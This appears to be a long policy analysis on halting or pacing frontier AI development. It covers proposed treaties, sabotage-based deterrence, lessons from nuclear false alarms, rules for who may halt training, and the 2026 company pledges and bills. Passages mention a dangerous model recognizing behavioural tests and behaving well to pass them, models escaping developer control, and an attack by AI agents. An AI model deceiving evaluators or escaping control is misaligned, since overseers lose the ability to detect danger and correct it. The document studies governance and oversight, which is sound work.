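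A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. Finke derives this period from how fast an outsider could catch up. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data center for them, members would need to be able to withdraw before it overtook them. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center would take 12 months to build, but the fastest completed build of a frontier data center took about four. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

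Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal because they are more worried about the country that leaves. Before leaving, that country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Finke wants a quick exit only because he assumes that some capable countries will not sign. If every capable country signed, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

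The two proposals differ most when governments disagree about whether the danger has passed. The limits in Finke's proposal lapse if the members cannot agree on new conditions or an extension, so a government that wants to resume need only refuse to compromise. The institute's draft keeps the limits in force until both the United States and China agree to change them.

### Whether a halt would become permanent or authoritarian

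That double veto supports the criticism that a halt could become permanent. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so governments should prepare for a halt lasting decades but could shorten it if alignment proved easier. They accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially. The Executive Council would also hold a review conference every three years.

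The reply explains why the drafters did not set an early deadline, but the veto remains. Suppose the alignment problem were solved and China expected American companies to benefit most from resuming. China could keep the restrictions in force for that reason alone, and the United States could escape them only by withdrawing and giving up its AI chips. A clause requiring each government to publish its reasons for refusing would at least make it harder to present a self-interested refusal as caution.

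Critics also fear that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers over computing and research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers but consider the present course worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Their draft would leave chips in private hands, and they suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and transparency as protections. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

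Their comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is only a few years away, monitoring several thousand researchers may be a minor intrusion compared with the concentration of power it would prevent. If it is many decades away, governments would gain monitoring powers long before any danger justified them. The restrictions could also spread to many more people as smaller computers became capable of dangerous training.

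### Enforcing a halt by threatened sabotage

Some strategists doubt that governments would voluntarily keep such an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a moratorium triggered by dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, would require armies to give up abilities they want. Without verification, each government would suspect the others of secret work and continue its own.

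Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on the threat of sabotage. A government has reason to fear a rival that is approaching superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. Governments would therefore disable such projects before completion, and developers who expected this would hold back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

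The attacks would escalate. A government might begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its data or slow its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary, but they recommend building large data centers far from cities in case strikes do happen.

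Nuclear deterrence depended on each side remaining vulnerable, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses partly to preserve that vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want governments to agree not to fortify data centers. They estimate that building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, which would give rivals more time to sabotage it.

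The main objection is that governments may misjudge what a rival is building. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was ahead, and both might enter a war expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks would add to the confusion, because a government might not know that a rival had compromised its systems.

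Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose a government watches 50 foreign data centers, one of which is training a superintelligence. Its analysts recognize 90 percent of dangerous projects but mistake 10 percent of harmless ones for dangerous. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so if the government attacked after every alarm, about 84 percent of the data centers it destroyed would be harmless.

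Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce these errors by publishing the steps of escalation in advance and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. Their scheme therefore needs much of the same verification as a treaty, although it could operate without a signed agreement while governments developed it. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

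The institute's draft, by Scher and colleagues, combines the two approaches. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project if they had credible evidence that it was aiming at superintelligence. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the other members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. The Executive Council would review the attack afterward. But if the United States attacked a Chinese data center, or China an American one, the attacker and its target would have to agree on whether the attack had been justified.

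## Nuclear launch authority and false alarms

A government that bombed a foreign data center on a mistaken warning could not take the attack back. Countries with nuclear weapons have faced this problem for decades. Their weapons must never work unless the right person gives the order, but they must always work when that person does, or an enemy might hope to attack without retaliation. Measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. A lock on a bomb stops a rogue officer from using it, but it also stops a loyal officer who has lost contact with headquarters during an attack.

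### One president, two officers and a code

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this sole authority to President Truman, who had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima but took control in August 1945, partly to prevent a trigger-happy general from using more bombs. Sole authority began as a restraint, but it does not restrain the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, and officers who doubted its legality would be more likely to seek changes than to refuse. Wellerstein (2020) finds that nearly every nuclear-armed state gives the decision to a single leader.

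Giving only the president launch authority is also risky, because an attack might kill the president or cut off communications. President Eisenhower therefore gave some commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. In 1961 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson scaled back these orders in 1968. As warning systems and communications improved, later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions, apparently ending with one for air defense in 1992.

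The two-person rule guards against a single disloyal or deranged officer. Two officers run each launch center for land-based missiles, and both must turn their keys at the same moment to cast one vote. Five such crews share a squadron of 50 missiles. Launching them takes two votes, so three crews cannot prevent a launch by refusing. Coded locks also block a launch until the crews enter codes that arrive with the order. The president carries a separate card to prove the president's identity to the Pentagon, which Bill Clinton reportedly lost for months.

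A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. Compton had months to wait for calculations about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but a president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles hit. The Pentagon could send out the order within a minute. Crews could launch land-based missiles two minutes after receiving it, and nobody could recall the missiles after launch.

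### The training tape of November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum reproduced in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The NORAD display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and staff could not immediately tell that they were fictitious.

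Doubts arose within a minute. The satellites that detect the heat of missile launches were working normally and had detected nothing, and the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles had detected nothing either. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, about half the time a missile from a nearby submarine would take to arrive.

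By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, without the president aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

Software that simulated an attack during a test somehow reached the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), although newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. The military built a separate site for testing, but seven months after the first alarm, a faulty chip caused new false alarms by replacing zeros with twos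 in messages about the number of incoming missiles.

The most dramatic story told about the 1979 false alarm is probably about the 1980 one. In the story, a 3 a.m. phone call tells Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles are coming, and he is a minute away from waking Carter when another call cancels the warning. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but that alarm came later in the morning. Kimball dates the call to June 3, 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), puts the start of that night's chip fault at 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

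Officers assessed warnings in up to three conferences, each with more senior people than the last. From January 1979 through June 1980, they held 147 initial conferences on possible threats to North America, or about two a week. Only four warnings led to the second conference, and none had ever led to the third, which would have included the president.

### Petrov's decision in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that monitored a new set of warning satellites. The computers reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and that Petrov decided in less than five minutes that it was false. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls that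 no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second of delay took time from the country's leaders.

He doubted the warning partly because five missiles could do little damage, and he expected a real attack to begin with a huge barrage. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had flaws. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual, though this was weak evidence at first because the radars could not see missiles beyond the horizon. Accounts differ on whether he reported a false alarm to his superiors or did not call them at all. He could be sure the alarm was false only when the missiles failed to arrive.

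The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rockets. Soviet engineers had chosen a viewing angle meant to reduce this kind of error, but that night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that caused it. The Soviet Union appears to have later launched more satellites to watch the same fields from a second angle.

Petrov's main argument would have failed against the American alarm of 1979, which looked like a full-scale attack. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. The Americans could check their alarm within minutes against a second kind of sensor, while Petrov had to rely mostly on his idea of how a war would start. Someone deciding whether an AI model is dangerous will often be closer to Petrov's position, but without even a settled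 idea of what the danger would look like.

### When continuing is the irreversible act

In a nuclear crisis, the officers who did nothing avoided the irreversible act. Launch crews don't launch unless they receive an order. With AI, continuing may be the irreversible act, because another month of training might produce a model that escapes control or that someone steals. A halted training run can usually restart from a saved copy. Caution therefore makes halting the default in AI, just as it makes waiting the default in nuclear command.

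A developer could put this into practice with permissions that expire. For example, a large training run might need an authorized person to renew its permission every 30 days. If the evaluators fell behind or the officials could not agree, training would stop. Under an ordinary rule that requires someone to order a halt, the same delay or disagreement would let training continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority security alerts also makes pausing the default.

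The American military treated reversible and irreversible acts differently. When the chip failed in June 1980, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, quickly sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because the bombers might have only minutes to escape and the crews could switch the engines off again. Sending the bombers to attack would have required many more steps and the approval of senior leaders. A halt to AI training is more like starting the engines than attacking, so a single unconfirmed warning can be enough to justify it.

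An automatic trigger is also more tolerable for an AI halt than for a nuclear launch because a false alarm would do less harm. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders, left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. If a computer had launched missiles automatically in 1983, when the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight for missiles, millions of people could have died. Stopping a training run by mistake would only cause the developer some delay. Nuclear alerts can also frighten the other side into acting. After the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". A rival that notices a halt in AI training has no reason to fear an attack, although it may see a chance to get ahead.

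A false halt still does harm. It idles expensive chips, delays useful research, and may let a less careful competitor take the lead. The harm is greater if the halt covers models already in use, because a hospital or a power company may depend on them. People may also stop taking alarms seriously. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the 1979 incident that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing. After the alarms of 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before sending crews to start their engines, even though that precaution was reversible.

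### One alarm or two

How much a second check helps depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose that reviewers examine 1,000 AI models, of which 5 percent, or 50, are dangerous. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but also raises an alarm for 10 percent of the safe ones. It will correctly flag 45 models and wrongly flag 95, so the share of alarms that are true is

45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32 percent.

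The reviewers could add a second test that is equally good and independent of the first. They could then halt work only if both tests raise an alarm, or halt if either one does.

| Rule for halting | Dangerous models halted, of 50 | Safe models halted, of 950 | Share of halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test raises an alarm | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Both of two tests do | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
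| Either of two tests does | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |

Requiring two alarms makes a halt far more credible, but reviewers miss 19 percent of the dangerous models instead of 10 percent. Compared with a single test, they avoid halting 85.5 safe models but let through 4.5 additional dangerous ones. That is 19 fewer false halts for each additional miss, so the second alarm is worth requiring only if missing a dangerous model is less than 19 times as bad as a false halt. If a false halt delays work by two weeks and a miss could kill many people, one alarm should be enough to stop. In a nuclear launch decision, acting on a false alarm is the catastrophe, so the same reasoning favors requiring as much confirmation as time allows.

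The second test can take place during the halt. If it comes out clean, it exactly cancels the first alarm, and the chance that the model is dangerous returns to 5 percent. A developer that restarted then would have no more evidence of safety than it had before any testing. A third test, if also clean, would lower the chance to about 0.6 percent.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent. American warning officers compare satellites, which detect heat, with radars, which detect solid objects, because few things cause false alarms in both. In June 1980, displays at two command posts showed an attack, but both posts were receiving messages from the same faulty NORAD equipment, so their agreement did not confirm an attack. Two behavioral tests of an AI model can share a flaw in the same way. If a dangerous model recognizes both as tests and behaves well, the second adds no protection.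 Records of what the model did in real use, or a study of its inner workings, would be a better second source.

### Who should hold the key

The power to halt AI work could belong to a company's chief executive, its board, an evaluator stationed inside the company, or a government agency. The chief executive can act fastest and has access to everything, but is also responsible for the revenue the company would lose in a halt. A board is further from that financial pressure, but it has less information and may be slow to meet. Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that emergency conferences about missile launches have often failed to reach the president's key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined. A halt that required the full board to meet could fail for the same reason.

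An embedded evaluator would see problems as they arose, but would need guaranteed access and protection from retaliation. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm and gave him no reward. He thought rewarding him would have forced them to punish the people responsible for the faulty system. An evaluator who halts a costly project may embarrass powerful people in the same way, whether or not the alarm is real. An agency has legal authority and no product to sell, but it depends on others for information, and politicians may press it to help a national champion.

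Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of determining whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. For AI, this would mean the people who judge whether an alarm is real should not also run the project it would stop. By that reasoning, the chief executive should not have sole authority over a halt but could be one of several people who share it.

The number of holders who must agree to a halt matters as much as who they are. Suppose all four have the power to halt, and each recognizes a dangerous model 60 percent of the time and mistakes a safe one for dangerous 5 percent of the time. If their judgments are independent and any one can stop the work, they halt 97 percent of the dangerous models and 19 percent of the safe ones. If two must agree, the figures fall to 82 percent and 1.4 percent. If all four must agree, they halt only 13 percent of the dangerous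 models.

Restarting should require more agreement than stopping. If any one holder could approve a restart, a dangerous model would be approved 87 percent of the time. If three of the four had to agree, the figure would be 18 percent, and no single holder could block a restart forever. It is therefore reasonable to let one holder stop the work and require three to restart it, provided that false halts are short. Real holders would not judge independently, though. A chief executive and a board that share a financial interest are likely to make the same mistake, so at least one of the three approvals should come from outside the company.

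### A promise to keep humans in control

In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar government statements since then. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility for weapons. India promised in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. In reports for a 2026 conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the Trump administration pledged to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, and Russia described human judgment as decisive.

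Nobody verifies that states follow the principle. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) likewise finds that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human control". An inspector would have to examine the most secret software a government owns, and the government could change it after the inspector left.

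The statement by Biden and Xi also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 arose in the warning systems, before any such decision. A leader with a few minutes to approve a response to an AI system's warning would still control the decision, but might be unable to check the warning. The American pledge is broader because it also requires human involvement in informing the president's decision.

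Most leaders can easily keep the promise, since it lets them retain a power they already have. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about weaker states that are losing ground, because such states might find automated launch decisions attractive. A promise to halt AI research asks developers and governments to give up something they want, so without verification it is likely to be less reliable than the nuclear promise.

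### Minutes and months

Launch authority is a poor model for AI in one important respect. A launch decision takes minutes, and everyone involved knows who gives the order and who carries it out. AI research consists of many decisions that staff make over months, such as extending a training run, trying a better method or giving a group of agents more access, and none of these has to look like a launch.

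The slower pace gives evaluators time to repeat a test or bring in outsiders, which Petrov could not do. But it also means a company that halts a model may never find out whether the model was dangerous, whereas Petrov knew within about half an hour that he had been right. The company's critics can always call the halt a mistake.

AI companies also have no shared chain of command. In 1983, one correct decision was enough to dismiss the alarm. If ten companies each train a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of stopping its own, the chance that all ten stop is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. Better controls inside each company would raise that figure, but they would not let one company stop a competitor that has no such controls.

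## The slowdown proposals of 2026

In the second half of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, and then their leaders, asked for measures that would bind every company, careless or not. Most of these measures would slow AI research, and few would halt it.

On July 28, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (the frontier is the most capable models of the day). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not say when it should be used. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or in the world, build AI above a given level of capability. On September 4, the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal calling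 on the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify.

Amodei's first essay followed on September 12. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. A recent attack by a group of AI agents had also convinced him that safety work was falling behind. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within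 nine hours. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

On September 29, the laboratories signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Such evaluators might discover that a company was breaking its own rules, but their presence alone does not slow any company down.

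Amodei published his second essay on November 30. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proposed that each laboratory prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Altman and Brockman's warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. By that argument, a guarantee of alignment would not be enough to justify continuing. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

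### Slowing and halting

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) also distinguishes pacing from pausing. He regards a pause as a blunder because work would later resume from a worse position. Pacing, as he describes it, means speeding up or slowing down depending on how well security and institutions are coping. He adds that nobody yet knows what this would mean in practice.

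Whether a slowdown is enough depends on how long alignment research takes. Suppose AI would become dangerous in two years at full speed, and halving the pace would postpone the danger to four. If alignment research takes three years, the slowdown is enough, and people keep most of the benefits of AI in the meantime. If it takes ten, the slowdown only postpones the disaster, while a halt that lasts until the research succeeds would still work.

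Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A slowdown in the United States alone might shrink that lead less than expected. Lifland and colleagues argue that it would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer American methods to steal.

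Anthropic has done something close to a conditional halt, though only for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it decided that they required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (as quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For this training run, Anthropic placed the burden of proof on itself and made safety the condition for starting. But it also set the standard and will judge whether it has met it, and its other research continued.

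### "We would stop"

In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds to the third reason, in brackets, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The condition is met only if Anthropic stops believing that safe AI is possible, and almost no evidence could force anyone to give up that belief. A person could be sure that the next Claude model will be unsafe, that nobody knows how to fix it and that a solution is twenty years away, and still hold it. The sentence also leaves open how doubtful Anthropic would have to become. If believing something means thinking it more likely than not, the company could put the chance that safe AI is impossible at 49 percent and continue. By comparison, Compton's reported limit for the chance of igniting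 the atmosphere was about three in a million.

Amodei does not define the "we" whose belief counts. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. If "we" means Anthropic's leaders, the decision rests with people whose strategy depends on the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's approach. He complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

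"Stop" could mean ending the training of new models, ending their use in research, or withdrawing the models that customers already use. The sentence also lacks a penalty, an exit condition, and a date for reviewing the question.

This sentence is stronger in one respect than the promises to delay in Anthropic's scaling policy, because it doesn't depend on what competitors are doing. Read literally, it commits Anthropic to stop even if a Chinese company continues. But Amodei made the promise in an essay, and Anthropic would still be tempted to carry on for the first reason he gives against pausing.

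A pledge that outsiders could check would concern a particular model. For example, Anthropic could promise not to begin pretraining its next model until its embedded evaluators agree in writing that the previous one met a published alignment standard. Anthropic already has evaluators and says it applied a standard in November, so it would mainly have to publish the standard and give up the final decision.

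### What the law would allow

Amodei had called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November outline for a law goes further. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks, including alignment, whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and embedded evaluators would check that safety practices worked as described. The government could use a defined administrative process to block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

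The outline also includes a waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

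The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in a House committee. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. (A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports.)

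Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published on October 16, would make a halt harder to obtain. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a risk was foreseeable and imminent. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the qualifying causes as a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

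| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a halt | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk from a listed cause | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, with court review | A federal court | The government |
| Who must prove what | The Secretary must justify the order | Commerce must prove danger in court | Unspecified for a block; no proof needed for the wait |
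| How long it lasts | 45 days, then 90, renewable | 45 days | Unspecified for a block; 60 to 90 days for the wait |

Both bills let work continue unless the government shows danger. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. That standard suits a halt that officials can reverse after a false alarm. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only on a new finding, so work would resume if officials did not act or could not agree. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it, so the bill is clearer than most company pledges about how a halt would end.

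Breaking an order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. One criterion for the bill's top tier is spending at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months, or about $9 million a day, so the maximum daily fine for one violation could roughly equal the daily AI spending of a company at the bottom of that tier. Willful violations would also be crimes.

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court in Anthropic's draft would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. The evaluators would need no license, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them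 to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated research.

Neither bill would allow an emergency halt merely because nobody could show that a model was aligned. A developer might have strong evidence that its methods would fail on the next generation of models, even though its present model posed no imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act's audits come closest to requiring proof of safety. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers to assess whether their precautions made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) requires a report at least every six months. Verifiers would recommend corrections for any weakness they found, but an emergency suspension would still require a separate finding by the Secretary.

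Amodei's outline could reverse the burden of proof for some models. One of his principles would block a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If the developer had to demonstrate those improvements, work would stop until it did. But the government could equally end up having to prove "unacceptable risk".

Anthropic's proposals in October and November are hard to reconcile. The leaked draft would override state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the draft's last edit to September 29, seventeen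 days after Amodei's first essay. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws needed revision. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that some of the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still deciding whether and how to make them policy.

### How much time a waiting period buys

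Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has estimated how long Amodei's proposals would delay automation. A 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

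These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental model improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a larger total gain from the 14-day wait but still finds it hopeless. He assumes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from a system it cannot stop, and that nothing happens during each wait. Humanity would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He intends both assumptions to favor Amodei.

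Most of the gap between 84 days and two weeks probably comes from the research that continues during a wait. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the one before, a figure invented for illustration. In 14 days with the old model, a company does work that would have taken 14 / 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days with the new one, so it loses 2.3 days. Over six generations, it loses 14 days. The same calculation gives 60 to 90 days for Amodei's longer wait. The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed than this example.

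The six-week postponement of pretraining does even less by this measure. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Researchers can keep improving their methods and other models in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can fall behind a rival without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. The postponement may also help more than the estimate implies if Anthropic uses the time to secure the model against theft, which was one of the postponement's two main purposes.

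### Computing caps or safety cases

The AI Futures Project would rather restrict the computing power used for research than make companies argue that each model is safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) sets out the project's objections to rules that require a company to halt if auditors reject its safety case.

Westover argues that even a perfect test of whether releasing a model would do harm would not be enough. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous. A company that waits until the danger is clear may also fail to stop in time, because its measures for slowing down may work less well than expected. A rule that targets risky releases might even encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do.

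According to Westover, nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable of causing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgments under pressure from companies, and would probably approve dangerous work. Regulators might also favor some companies, or prolong a halt until an adversary took the lead.

Westover suggests several stopgaps that do not require judging a model. Congress could bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or any model made after January 2026. It could also limit spending on computing for AI research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

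Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a milder limit. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for research that does not improve capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as one of the treaties already proposed.

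A cap avoids the dispute over who must prove danger or safety, because auditors only have to measure how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every other restriction on research needs the same measurements. For instance, a company could evade Amodei's waiting period by running its new model on computers that nobody was monitoring.

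Auditors would still have to separate capability research from safety research, and the two overlap. If a company under a 15 percent cap used another 10 percent of its computing power for capability research disguised as safety work, it would exceed the legal limit by two-thirds.

A cap may also take computing power from the wrong place. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In his main calculation, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. Larsen and Dean's illustration instead gives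 customers much more computing power.

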